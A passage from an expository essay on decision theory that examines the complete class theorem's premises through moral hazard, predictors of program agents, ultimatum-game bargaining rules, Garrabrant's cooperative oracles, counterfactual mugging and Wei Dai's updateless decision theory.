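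If the agent is software, a predictor needs no unusual powers. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a short program that stores a copy of the agent and runs the copy to compute what the agent would have done if all its past rewards had been zero.

### The archer and the coin

Economists have mostly studied a more ordinary kind of influence, in which the agent's efforts change the probabilities. They call it moral hazard, a term from insurance, where someone who has insured a house for more than it is worth may take less care to prevent a fire.

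Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, describes an Olympic archer who will get $100,000 either for winning or for losing, depending on a coin toss. If he insists on having the coin tossed before the contest, he probably means to aim according to the result. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann's derivation of subjective probability rules out such a preference with the reversal of order axiom, which requires the agent not to care whether a coin is tossed before or after the state becomes known. The axiom plays much the same role in their derivation as premise 3 does in the complete class theorem.

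Drèze weakens the axiom. In his version, the agent may prefer the early toss but never strictly prefers the late one, since early information cannot hurt. He also assumes that the timing doesn't matter when one of the options pays the same in every state. With the other standard axioms, this leads to a set P of probability distributions instead of a single prior. A bet that is worth v(s) in state s then has the value

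V = max Σ p(s)v(s), over all p in P.

In other words, the agent picks the best distribution that it can bring about for the bet it holds.

For example, suppose there are two states, and the agent can raise the probability of either one to 0.8 at no cost. A bet that pays 1 in the first state is worth 0.8, because the agent will work to bring that state about, and a bet that pays 1 in the second state is worth 0.8 for the same reason. No single prior fits both values, since the two probabilities would add up to 1.6. If a fair coin picks one of the two bets and the agent sees the result before starting work, the gamble is also worth 0.8. But if the coin toss comes after the work, the agent has an even chance of winning in either state, so its efforts make no difference and the gamble is worth 0.5.

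This agent looks non-Bayesian only if the table omits its efforts. We can treat each combination of a bet and an effort as one policy, with dependency hypotheses as the states. "Bet on the first state and work for it" is worth 0.8, and so is the matching policy for the second state. A mixture of the two is also worth 0.8, the average of their payoffs. Flipping the coin late is a different policy, which mixes the bets but not the efforts. Ordinary causal influence is therefore a much smaller problem for the theorem than a predictor who responds to mixing.

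It is hard to tell what such an agent believes if nobody can observe its efforts. In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) points out that Drèze's formula values each bet by its best expected utility over a set of distributions, whereas a well-known model of caution uses the worst. Someone who sees only the agent's bets cannot tell whether it influences events or has no influence and is merely optimistic.

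Edi Karni avoids this problem by assuming that actions are observable. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni 2008), the agent chooses plans that specify an action and a bet for each piece of information it might receive. Its choices determine a unique prior and, for each action, a set of updated probabilities that follow Bayes' rule. *Bayesian decision theory with action-dependent probabilities and risk attitudes* (Karni 2013) extends the theory to let actions change the agent's attitude to risk as well.

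Drèze later applied a similar approach to a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores when a storm may be coming. Taking on a volunteer crew would make it less likely that a storm breaks the mast, but wouldn't change the storm's path. The sailor therefore needs different probabilities of losing the mast with and without a crew, but only one probability for the storm.

Drèze and Karni show that a theory of expected utility does not need the same probabilities for every act. But they rely on axioms about preferences among bets and lotteries, so they do not provide a new argument from Pareto improvements. Drèze also excludes games of strategy, where it may be reasonable to want a coin tossed late. Tax inspectors, for instance, wait until everyone has filed before picking which returns to check. Warning the selected people before they file would save work, because they could prepare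 their documents, but everyone else would then know that their own returns would not be checked.

### Tossing the coin in private

A defender of the complete class theorem might reply that the agent should privately toss its coin and commit to the resulting bet before the predictor looks. The predictor then finds an agent certain to take (1,10) or one certain to take (10,1), and pays in either case. The agent can again get (5.5, 5.5), which dominates (2,2). If it can mix any of its policies this way, the attainable set is convex, so every undominated policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior.

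This reply is correct if the predictor examines only the agent that exists after the toss. It fails if the predictor read the agent's program beforehand and found the instruction to toss a coin, because the early toss is then part of the policy that the predictor responds to. As Bell and colleagues note, someone who knows a program's source code may be able to predict the probability of each choice even if they can't predict which one the program will make.

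A predictor who can also foresee how the coin will land may be less of a problem, provided it responds only to the agent's final choice. An agent that randomises in Newcomb's problem then gets the one-box payoff whenever the coin picks one box and the two-box payoff whenever it picks both. Its expected payoff is the average of the two, so premise 3 holds. Bell and colleagues observe that this version of the problem is an ordinary decision process, with no special dependence on the policy.

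Privacy also matters against the hostile party from the earlier example, who chooses the worse world for whatever bet the agent holds. The agent gets 1 if the hostile party can see the result of an early toss, and 5.5 if the coin lands after they have chosen the world or if they never learn the result. The agent therefore strictly prefers a late toss to an early one that the hostile party can see, which violates even Drèze's weaker axiom.

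The agent also has to remember the result. The agent with three buttons could toss a coin before the first press and write down which button to use. This plan would be worth 5.5 in either world. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such aids in their model.

So the reply works only for an agent with a random device that it can use before anyone responds to its policy, and whose result it can remember and keep secret. Many agents have one, but whether an agent does depends on its circumstances, not its rationality. It would be strange if someone had to assign probabilities to the two worlds only because they own a coin that a predictor has overlooked.

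### Policies that contradict the state

A private coin does not solve a separate problem with premise 4, which requires every policy to have a definite payoff in every state. Suppose the agent is a deterministic program. Logic then determines its output, as it does the result of a long multiplication, and some policies contradict some states.

The Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs is a simple case. If we leave out the combinations that cannot occur, the table looks like this:

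| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | no payoff |
| Defect | no payoff | 1 |

Neither column has a payoff for both policies, so we cannot compare them state by state. We also cannot plot their payoff vectors, because each is missing a coordinate. A prior over the two columns does not help, since it would assign a weight to a payoff that does not exist.

If we fill the gaps, the result depends on what we put in them. A causal theorist puts 0 in the top row and 3 in the bottom row, which makes defecting a Pareto improvement. If we instead fill each gap with the payoff that the row's policy actually leads to, the rows become (2,2) and (1,1), and cooperating is the Pareto improvement. If we put 0 in both gaps, neither policy dominates the other.

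The problem is worse if a state is a complete description of the world, including the agent's own program. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, a deterministic procedure in a deterministic world selects exactly one action. If we remove everything that contradicts this, only one policy is left, and it is undominated only because there is nothing to compare it with.

A Bayesian with perfect knowledge of logic has the same problem. The usual theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent that knows its own source code should already know what it will do, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes. It then gives every other action probability zero, so the expected utility conditional on any of those actions is undefined.

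An obvious remedy is to make the agent slightly uncertain about its own action. Soares and Fallenstein object that this can make the agent consider the wrong circumstances. Suppose it is almost certain to choose a bad action, and would choose the good one only if cosmic rays damaged its hardware. If it chooses the good action, its hardware is probably damaged, and it would pay a lot to be reset. The good action therefore looks expensive, although the action itself is fine. *Embedded Agency* likewise warns that realistic agents, which do not know every logical truth, may still have problems if they know their own actions too early.

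Bell and colleagues avoid the gaps by stipulating a reward for every action, even those the agent's policy never takes. This is reasonable for a modeler, who decides how the environment works, but an agent in the real world needs some other way to determine what those actions would have led to. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that no satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals existed. The complete class theorem starts from a table in which every cell has a payoff, so without such a theory, Demski's question of whether the theorem can work in a logical setting is not yet well defined.

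## Why an agent might refuse a Pareto improvement

Premise 6 says that an agent ought to take any available Pareto improvement. The problems so far have been with the other premises, and Demski thinks there should be no reason to decline. But people do turn down offers that would leave both sides better off, and this can be sensible if others decide what to offer by predicting what those people will accept.

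### Four units out of ten

In the ultimatum game, Ann suggests how to divide 10 units between herself and Ben, and Ben accepts or refuses. If he refuses, both get nothing. They play once, and each unit is worth 1 to whoever gets it.

Suppose Ann offers Ben 1 unit and keeps 9, and both get nothing if he refuses. Accepting is a Pareto improvement on refusing, because it leaves both better off. A causal decision theorist in Ben's place would accept. So would an evidential decision theorist, because the offer has already arrived and refusing it is no longer evidence of a better one. If Ann can predict this, she will offer 1. If she predicts that Ben will refuse anything below 9, her best option is to offer him 9. But Ann might be just as stubborn, in which case both get nothing.

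In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked for a policy between these extremes. He imagines that your program and another can read each other's code and play a Prisoner's Dilemma four times. In each round, the scores are (3,3), with yours first, if both cooperate and (2,2) if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. The totals are (12,12) if both always cooperate and (8,8) if both always defect. The other program will cooperate in three rounds if you cooperate in all four, for totals of (9,14), and will otherwise always defect.

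Accepting (9,14) is better for both than (8,8), but Yudkowsky would refuse, because if you accept, every program that can read your code has a reason to offer you (9,14) instead of (12,12). But he would accept an expected payoff of (10,11) from a program that sincerely thought (12,12) unfair to it, because that program gets less than 12 and so gains nothing by having a different idea of fairness. His rule is to accept less than your fair share only if the other side also gets less than what you consider its fair share.

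Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, turned this rule into a probability. If Ben thinks 5 units each is fair and Ann offers him x, which is less than 5, he accepts with probability

(5 ÷ (10 − x))^1.01.

Without the exponent, Ann would expect exactly 5 from any such offer, since she keeps 10 − x with probability 5 ÷ (10 − x). The exponent makes her expectation fall slightly as her offer gets worse. For an offer of 4, Ben accepts with probability 0.832, so Ann expects 0.832 × 6 = 4.99 and Ben expects 0.832 × 4 = 3.33. The last two columns below use acceptance rates that Yudkowsky quotes from an experiment with people:

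| Offer to Ben | Chance that Ben accepts | Ann expects | Ben expects | People who accept | Proposer then expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 96% | 4.80 |
| 4 | 0.832 | 4.99 | 3.33 | 79% | 4.74 |
| 3 | 0.712 | 4.98 | 2.14 | 45% | 3.15 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 4.98 | 1.24 | 27% | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.552 | 4.97 | 0.55 | 20% | 1.80 |

People punish low offers much more harshly than the rule requires. That may be wise if some responders accept low offers too often. Suppose most responders accept an offer of 3 units 70 per cent of the time, but a few accept it 90 per cent of the time. Offering 3 is then worth 4.9 units on average to a proposer who faces the first kind of responder, and 6.3 to one who faces the second. Yudkowsky calculates that offering 3 beats an even split if more than one responder in 14 is of the second kind. The others then have to refuse more often to protect themselves.

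*Ultimatum game: regret or fairness?* (2023) reports that responders tend to reject offers below 20 to 25 per cent of the sum, and uses a theory of regret to explain why. Yudkowsky's view is that people refuse in order to discourage low offers, and he points to an experiment that fits this view. People accept 2 units far more readily when the rules prevent the proposer from offering more. They then have no reason to refuse as a way of discouraging low offers, because the offer could not have been higher. If they simply disliked unequal outcomes, they would refuse 2 units as before.

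If Ann honestly believes that 6 units for her and 4 for him is fair, Ben's policy leaves both worse off than they could be. She offers him 4, and they expect 4.99 and 3.33. Both would do better if Ben always accepted (6,4), or if they agreed on (5,5). Yudkowsky devised the rule in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining rule can both reach an undominated outcome and give the parties no incentive to lie about their utilities. He wanted to lose as little as possible while keeping the incentives right. A reader of the 2024 post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* suggested that Ben accept any share with a probability equal to that share. This also makes an even split Ann's best offer, but they would lose far more, because Ben would accept 4 units only 40 per cent of the time and refuse half of all even splits.

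In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2013 post, Armstrong suggested giving each person the share that the other considers fair for them. Ann would get 5, because Ben thinks she deserves 5, and Ben would get 4. This is better for both than 4.99 and 3.33. One reader objected that under this rule Ann's opinion determines only what Ben gets, so she could lower his share out of spite, or threaten to, without reducing her own. Under Yudkowsky's rule, lowering his share would also slightly reduce hers. The same reader admitted that preferring Yudkowsky's rule for this reason looks like blackmail, though of a minor and harmless kind.

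The rule also assumes that Ann makes a single offer and can't make it to anyone else. If she can offer 5 after Ben refuses 1, she expects about 0.55 × 9 + 0.45 × 5 = 7.2. Ben could prevent this by refusing all later offers after turning one down, but then he would miss deals with people who have honestly reconsidered. And if Ann can make the same low offer to someone else, she loses little when Ben refuses, so he has to consider her alternatives when deciding how often to refuse.

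### Fair sets

Garrabrant generalised Yudkowsky's idea in a series of posts, which *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes as joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* presents the bargaining model.

The game has finitely many players, each with finitely many actions. Each player chooses a probability for each of its actions, and an outcome is a list of everyone's choices. Each player has a utility function that varies continuously with the outcome, and a fair set, which contains the outcomes in which the player does not consider itself exploited. A player's fair set may include outcomes in which it exploits others.

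Not every set of outcomes can be a fair set. There must be a rule that gives, for every outcome, one or more acceptable choices for the player, and the fair set must consist of exactly those outcomes in which the player's actual choice is among the acceptable ones. The rule has to meet two conditions:

- The acceptable choices for each outcome form a convex set, so any mixture of two acceptable choices is acceptable too.
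- The rule has a closed graph. This means that if a sequence of outcomes approaches a limit, and acceptable choices for those outcomes also approach a limit, the second limit is acceptable for the first.

Such a rule is a Kakutani map. The conditions imply that whatever the others do, the player can avoid being exploited.

To settle the game, Garrabrant takes the outcomes that lie in everyone's fair set and picks one that is undominated within this shared set, which he calls Pareto-optimal. If there are several, the model picks one arbitrarily. To prove that at least one exists, we can proceed in five steps:

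1. Combine the players' rules into one, which lists the acceptable choices of every player at once. The combined rule is also a Kakutani map.
2. By Kakutani's theorem, such a rule has a fixed point, an outcome that is among its own acceptable responses. Every player's choice is acceptable there, so the outcome lies in every fair set, and the shared set is not empty.
3. The shared set is closed, because the combined rule has a closed graph, and it is bounded, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A continuous function therefore reaches a maximum on it.
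4. Keep only the outcomes in the shared set that are best for the first player. Among these, keep only those that are best for the second player, and so on through all the players. Something always remains.
5. Take any outcome that remains, and suppose that another outcome in the shared set were a Pareto improvement on it. The other outcome could not be better for the first player, so it would be equally good, and would have survived the first round. It could then not be better for the second player either, and so on. So it is better for nobody, which is a contradiction.

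The proof breaks every tie in the first player's favour, but it only has to show that a Pareto-optimal outcome exists. The procedure does not have to pick the outcome that this tie-breaking produces.

### Demanding more than half

Garrabrant's examples use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. If Ann cooperates with probability p and Ben with probability q, their utilities are

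Ann: 2q − p, and Ben: 2p − q.

Mutual cooperation gives each of them 1, and mutual defection gives each of them 0.

Suppose first that Ann and Ben each consider an outcome fair unless the other gets more. For Ann this means 2q − p ≥ 2p − q, or p ≤ q. This is a valid fair set because it comes from the rule "cooperate with probability min(p, q)". Ben's fair set is q ≤ p. The two sets share only the outcomes where p = q, and the best of these for both is p = q = 1, so they cooperate fully and get 1 each.

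Now suppose that Ann thinks she should cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while Ben always cooperates. She would get 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and he would get 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. To give Ben a reason to agree, she insists that for every unit by which she falls short of 1.1, he must fall at least 0.1 short of 0.8. Writing A for Ann's utility and B for Ben's, she considers an outcome fair if

B ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − A) = 0.69 + 0.1A.

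Substituting the formulas for A and B gives 2.1p ≤ 0.69 + 1.2q, which simplifies to p ≤ (4q + 2.3)/7. If Ben always cooperates, this allows p = 0.9, as intended.

Ben makes the same demand in reverse, so he requires A ≤ 0.69 + 0.1B. Substituting his condition into hers gives B ≤ 0.759 + 0.01B, so B is at most 0.759/0.99, or about 0.77. The same limit applies to A. A and B both reach this limit when p = q = 23/30, so this is the only Pareto-optimal outcome in the shared set. Each agent cooperates about 77 per cent of the time and gets about 0.77, although full cooperation would give each of them 1.

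Even if Ann accepted Ben's terms, both would get more than 0.77, since she would get 0.8 and he would get 1.1. But if Ben expects her to accept any improvement on 0.77, he has no reason to demand less than 1.1. If she instead insists on treating both of them equally, his demand gets him only 0.77, whereas agreeing to equal treatment would have got him 1. So a policy of refusing such improvements can make large demands unprofitable.

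The factor of 0.1 determines how much they lose. With a factor of zero, each would cap the other at 0.8 and they would get 0.8 each, as under Armstrong's suggestion. With a factor of 0.5, they would get only 0.5 each. A harsher mismatch can prevent cooperation entirely. If Ann never cooperates more often than Ben, and Ben always cooperates 1 percentage point less often than Ann, or never if she cooperates less than 1% of the time, then their fair sets share only mutual defection.

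"Exploited" has an unusual sense in this model, because Ann's fair set keeps Ben from gaining by defecting but doesn't keep her from losing. If Ben always defects, her demand for 1.1 still allows her to cooperate up to a third of the time, which would leave her with −0.33 and Ben with 0.66. She considers this fair because Ben gets less than 0.8.

The model may also allow too many outcomes. In Garrabrant's last example, Ann wants equal treatment, while Ben always cooperates and considers any outcome fair if he cooperates in it. Ann can then cooperate with any probability. Raising that probability helps Ben and hurts her, so all the resulting outcomes, from (2,−1) to (1,1), are Pareto-optimal. A reader suggested repeating the procedure on the remaining outcomes until only equally good ones were left. Garrabrant replied that this would not work, because players can use their own actions to rule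 out outcomes in the original game but not within the Pareto-optimal set.

Garrabrant says the model replaces the problem of dividing a group's gains with one in which each player has to define what would be fair to it. He leaves open how a player should do this. Yudkowsky likewise assumes that each agent already has a definition of fairness, and asks only how to use it. "Equal treatment" also requires a common scale for the players' utilities, as equal weights did in Harsanyi's theorem.

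### The bystander

Suppose that a third person, Carl, watches Ann and Ben. His utility is minus the sum of theirs, −(p + q), so he wants both of them to defect. He has no moves of his own, so his fair set contains every outcome.

The three utilities now always add up to zero, so nobody can gain unless someone else loses, and every outcome is Pareto-optimal. Carl's existence has therefore removed the reason for choosing full cooperation. If Ann and Ben want equal treatment, the procedure may pick any outcome with p = q, including mutual defection.

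*Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima* deals with this by recording who depends on whom. A player depends on anyone whose actions affect its utility or its fair set, and on anyone those players depend on. Ann and Ben depend on each other, and Carl depends on both, but neither depends on Carl.

A stratified Pareto improvement for a player makes that player better off without harming anyone in its group of mutually dependent players. Players whom the group depends on, but who do not depend on the group, must keep acting as before. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is such an improvement for Ann, because she and Ben both gain and Carl is outside their group. No such improvement exists for Carl, because Ann and Ben would have to keep acting as before and only their actions affect him. Only full cooperation is therefore stratified Pareto-optimal for everyone.

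With finitely many players, such an outcome always exists. To construct it, we first find a group of players who depend only on each other and pick a Pareto-optimal outcome for them within their fair sets. We then hold their actions fixed, move on to players who depend only on that group and each other, and continue until no players are left.

This procedure needs a starting point, which an infinite chain of players may lack. Suppose there is a player for every integer. Each player picks a probability and wants it to be as high as possible, but considers it fair only if it is half the previous player's probability, or if the previous player picked zero. Going back along the chain, any positive probability would have to keep doubling until it exceeded 1, which is impossible. So there are always players at zero whose predecessors are also at zero, and since any of them could fairly pick more,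 no outcome is stratified Pareto-optimal for everyone. Garrabrant therefore also allows limits of outcomes that are stratified Pareto-optimal for a given player. The outcome where everyone picks zero is such a limit for every player, and he proves that some outcome always meets this weaker standard for all players at once.

A reader found a more practical problem. Suppose Carl must give a bonus of 10⁻¹⁰ to either Ann or Ben, and his own utility is still minus the sum of theirs. Everyone now depends on everyone else, so every outcome with p = q is acceptable again, although Ann and Ben should clearly still ignore him. Garrabrant agreed but had no solution. Another reader proposed treating dependence as a matter of degree, measured by how much one player's actions can change another's utility, which would make Carl's influence negligible.

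### Oracles that choose between predictions

Garrabrant wanted to use these ideas for programs that predict each other. If Ann's program runs Ben's to predict it, and Ben's runs Ann's, neither may ever finish. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that avoids this regress. A program can ask it whether another program, using the same oracle, will output 1 with a probability above some number. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above that number and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the two are equal. Suppose a program asks whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

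There are many reflective oracles, because predictions can often be consistent in more than one way. If Ann and Ben each cooperate with the same probability as the other, an oracle can correctly predict 0 for both or 1 for both. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle whose predictions are roughly Pareto-optimal, in the stratified sense, for the programs involved. Ordinary Pareto optimality would be useless here, because for every program with a utility function there is another with the opposite utility function.

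The oracle can choose only among predictions that would come true if it made them. If Ann and Ben each take the best action given the other's move, both defect, so a cooperative oracle has to predict defection. The oracle helps only programs that already respond to cooperation with cooperation.

Garrabrant stopped writing the series because a co-author was turning it into a paper, and later said he did not intend to return to the subject. A continuation from 2018 sketches a proof that some reflective oracle meets the weaker, limiting standard for every program, and the full standard for programs in ordinary finite games. It also states, without proof, that if the players in a finite game respond continuously to each other, every Pareto-optimal outcome in their shared fair set has a cooperative oracle that leads to it.

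An oracle like this cannot exist as an actual computer, so *Distributed Cooperation* proposes a procedure that could replace it. The procedure divides the space of outcomes into small cells. Each player ranks the cells by its utility at their midpoints, and always ranks a Pareto improvement above the cell it improves on. The players then repeatedly adjust their responses to rule out the cells they like least, until one cell is left. If another cell were a Pareto improvement on the last one, every player would have ranked it higher, so nobody would have ruled it out while the last one remained.

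A reader noticed that comparing only midpoints can miss large improvements. One cell's midpoint might give three players (2, 2, 3) and another's (100, 100, 2.9999999), while a point close to the second midpoint gives (100, 100, 3). That point is a Pareto improvement on the first midpoint, but the second midpoint is not, so the procedure may end at (2, 2, 3) however small the cells are. The post's author accepted the objection and proposed the weaker goal of finding an outcome that no other outcome improves on by more than a small amount for every player.

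### Can possible worlds make demands?

Demski's suggestion that this kind of bargaining might lead to a non-Bayesian decision theory relies on an analogy between people and states. Suppose a single agent has a policy that gives a utility of 0.77 in each of two worlds, and declines one that gives a utility of 1 in each. The second policy has a higher expected utility under every prior, so no prior can justify declining it. If declining could be rational, the complete class theorem would no longer support Bayesian decision theory, even where the other five premises hold.

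Ann's reason for refusing does not usually apply to possible worlds. She refuses in order to influence what Ben demands, but an agent that keeps (2,2) instead of tossing a coin for (5.5,5.5) does not improve the options available in either world. In Yudkowsky's example, nobody should refuse to harvest a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

But a state can include other agents who respond to the agent's policy. For example, Ann may not know what kind of person Ben is. He might insist on 1.1 whatever she does, he might treat both of them equally whatever she does, or he might first learn her policy and then choose whichever demand pays him best. Each of these is a dependency hypothesis, and Ann has no influence over which one is true. Using the utilities from Garrabrant's game, her payoffs are:

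| Ann's policy | Ben always insists on 1.1 | Ben always treats both equally | Ben adapts to her policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 0.8 if Ben insists on 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Treat both equally | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insist on 1.1 herself | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.10 |

None of the three policies dominates another. If the columns have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, equal treatment has an expected utility of about 0.95, compared with 0.90 for insisting and at most 0.88 for accepting. A Bayesian with this prior therefore chooses equal treatment. If it turns out that Ben always insists, she gets 0.77 and passes up an outcome that would have given her 0.8 and him 1.1.

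We can describe Ann's refusal as ordinary maximisation of expected utility, provided she chooses between whole policies. She turns down a Pareto improvement between two people in one state, but it is not a Pareto improvement across states, because the policy of accepting it would leave her 0.2 worse off if Ben adapts. Her refusal does not violate premise 6 and does not by itself lead to a non-Bayesian theory of individual choice.

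Ann's best choice also depends on what she believes about Ben. If she rules out the middle column, insisting on 1.1 dominates equal treatment, because a Ben who adapts would rather accept 0.8 than get 0.77. But Ben can reason the same way about her. A reader of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* similarly pointed out that someone making a threat has as much reason as the target to adopt a policy that ignores what the other will do. Fairness might give Ann and Ben a point to agree on, but the prior and the utilities in the table don't establish that an even split is fair. If each tries to commit before the other, the result is a commitment race.

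Some Pareto improvements can be safe to accept even between agents like these. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) summarises a 2024 result about agents that can see enough of each other's decision-making. Such agents plausibly have individual reasons to adopt strategies that, if everyone adopts them, guarantee each at least as much as its least preferred trade would give it. Suppose that any trade would give each party at least 2, and that each would lose 10 if the negotiation failed. They can then agree to fall back on at least 2 each. An agent could have had that much by giving in completely, so it gains nothing by holding out for it. This improvement therefore doesn't reward larger demands the way accepting 0.8 would.

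Demski's suggestion works better if we apply it to Ann and Ben as a pair. Their joint outcome of (0.77, 0.77) is worse for both of them than (1, 1), so no weighting of their utilities makes it the best available. Each may be maximising expected utility, but together they do not act like a single agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. A single agent could be non-Bayesian in this sense if its parts bargained with each other and had reason to resist each other's demands. Demski did not develop the idea that far in 2018.

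Some non-Bayesian theories of bargaining do not start from refusing Pareto improvements. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory designed for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true one, and argues that it typically leads to Pareto-efficient outcomes in repeated two-player games. The post also criticises approaches that require all agents to pick the same fixed point from an enormous number. Cooperative oracles are open to this criticism because they work only if all players use the same oracle.

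If Ann could recognise the Ben in the column where he always insists, it might seem best for her to accept 0.8 from him and treat everyone else equally. Readers of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* discussed a similar problem. Everyone swerves to avoid a rolling boulder, so an agent might profit by making itself as unresponsive as a boulder, or by sending a representative with no authority to negotiate. The author, Mikhail Samin, replied that one should swerve for natural boulders but not for those that someone created to make people swerve. By the same reasoning, a borrower should pay the mortgage, because the lender would repossess the house for its own benefit and not just to influence borrowers.

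Ann should therefore accept 0.8 only if Ben would be stubborn whether or not he expected people like her to give in. If he made himself stubborn because he expected them to give in, her policy is to refuse, even though his demand is now fixed and refusing leaves her with 0.77 instead of 0.8.

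## Updateless choice and bargaining between hypotheses

Ann's refusal of 0.8 is an example of updateless choice. An agent is updateless if it follows the policy that was best before it observed anything, even when that policy now looks worse. An updateless agent compares whole policies, as in the complete class theorem, so its choices can conflict with Bayes' rule.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A being called Omega, which is completely honest and can predict your decisions, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin and that the coin landed tails. It asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You had not heard of the offer before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again. Treating dollars as utilities, your policies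 have these payoffs:

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | 10,000 | −100 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950. Once you know the coin landed tails, paying loses 100. The buyer of the factory lot could update on the test and then choose the best action. That method fails here because what you would do on tails determines what you get on heads.

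Paying is better on heads and refusing is better on tails, so both policies are undominated and the Pareto argument alone cannot determine which to choose. Paying is Bayes-optimal if the probability of heads is at least 1/101, and refusing is if it is at most 1/101.

But someone who refuses probably treats the coin as fair in other decisions, in which case the argument does favour paying. Suppose that before the toss you can also accept a bet that wins 200 on heads and loses 150 on tails. Treating the coin as fair, you value the bet at 25, so you accept it. If you later refuse to pay Omega, you end up with 200 on heads and −150 on tails. If you had declined the bet and paid Omega, you would have had 10,000 on heads and −100 on tails, which is better in both states.

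A defender of refusing can answer that heads is no longer possible. If we delete the heads column, refusing is a Pareto improvement on paying. So the two sides disagree about whether the table should still include states the agent has ruled out. The complete class theorem includes these states, because its payoff vectors have an entry for every state that was possible at the start.

In a symmetric version, proposed in a discussion on LessWrong, the case for paying doesn't depend on the prior. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays gets $9,900 in either state, and one that never pays gets $0, so always paying is a Pareto improvement. An agent that updates still refuses, because once it has seen how the coin landed, keeping the $100 leaves it $100 richer than paying would.

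Another participant asked why an agent could not simply not care what happens to its counterparts in worlds that are not actual. Such an agent seems consistent at any one moment. Before the toss, though, it would want to become an agent that pays, because it does not yet know which world is actual.

*Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, makes a similar point about the original mugging. Causal and evidential decision theorists refuse to pay, but both would agree to pay if someone offered them the deal early enough. For the causal theorist, early enough means before Omega examines them to make its prediction, because they think their choice can't affect the prediction after that.

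An updating agent might also pay if Omega makes its prediction by running a simulation. An agent that sees tails may then be the simulated one, in a world where the coin really landed heads. If it gives this a probability of one half, and cares about money outside the simulation, paying again has an expected value of 4,950.

### Wei Dai's theory

A few months after Nesov's post, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) set out what became updateless decision theory, or UDT. In UDT, the agent is a program that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns a decision. The possible worlds are also programs, and some of them run the agent or predict what it will return. The agent has preferences about how all of these programs run.

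When the agent receives an input, it considers what would happen in each world for each decision it could return for that input. It then returns the decision with the highest expected utility over all the worlds. Even if the input conflicts with a world, the agent does not set that world's probability to zero. If its decision makes no difference to some world, that world adds the same amount to every option's expected utility, so the agent can ignore it. In the mugging, what happens in the heads world depends on what the agent would do on tails, so the agent still counts the heads world, and it pays.

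In ordinary cases the theory agrees with Bayes' rule. In Wei Dai's example, an agent forecasts the colour of each ball drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls, and a proper scoring rule rewards accuracy. If the first ball is red, the best forecast for the second is a 4/9 chance of red, because four of the remaining nine balls are red. The agent reaches this forecast by choosing the policy with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls.

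The first version of the theory was flawed because it picked a decision for one input at a time. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. If the agent thinks it would have chosen $10 in that case with probability r, choosing $10 is worth $10r on average and choosing $20 is worth $20(1 − r). So it chooses $10 if r is above 2/3, and may end up with $10 whichever way the coin lands, although $20 either way would be a Pareto improvement.

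Wei Dai fixed this in 2010 by having the agent choose its whole policy at once. In a comment on *UDT1.01*, a later series about the theory, he recalled having assumed that choosing the best output for each input would somehow lead to the best overall policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the corrected rule as choosing the policy f with the highest value of

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over the possible histories E.

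Each E describes what happens in all the worlds, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f. Once the agent has found the best f, it only has to look up what f prescribes for its input.

The agent needs M because it may not be able to work out all the consequences of its policy. Wei Dai assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and left open how it would work. Without M, some policies may have no definite payoff in some states, which was the problem with premise 4. Functional decision theory needs something similar.

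### Preferences without probabilities

In 2018, cousin_it suggested dropping probabilities from this picture. The agent would have one utility function over combined outcomes, each of which lists what happens in every possible world. In the mugging, it would prefer (10,000, −100) to (0, 0), or the reverse. It would not need a rule for updating, because nothing it observed would change these preferences.

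If two such agents have utility functions U and V, any Pareto-optimal way of merging them behaves like an agent that maximises aU + bV, for some weights a and b. This is the same theorem as the one about people, so U and V must measure preferences among gambles. The theorem does not determine a and b, and cousin_it said the approach went no further than this.

The merger works even if we would ordinarily say that the agents disagree about the facts. In the cake example, U and V would already include Ann's and Ben's beliefs about the colour. The merged agent could therefore settle their bet with the weights a and b fixed, whereas the weights in Critch's model had to shift as evidence came in.

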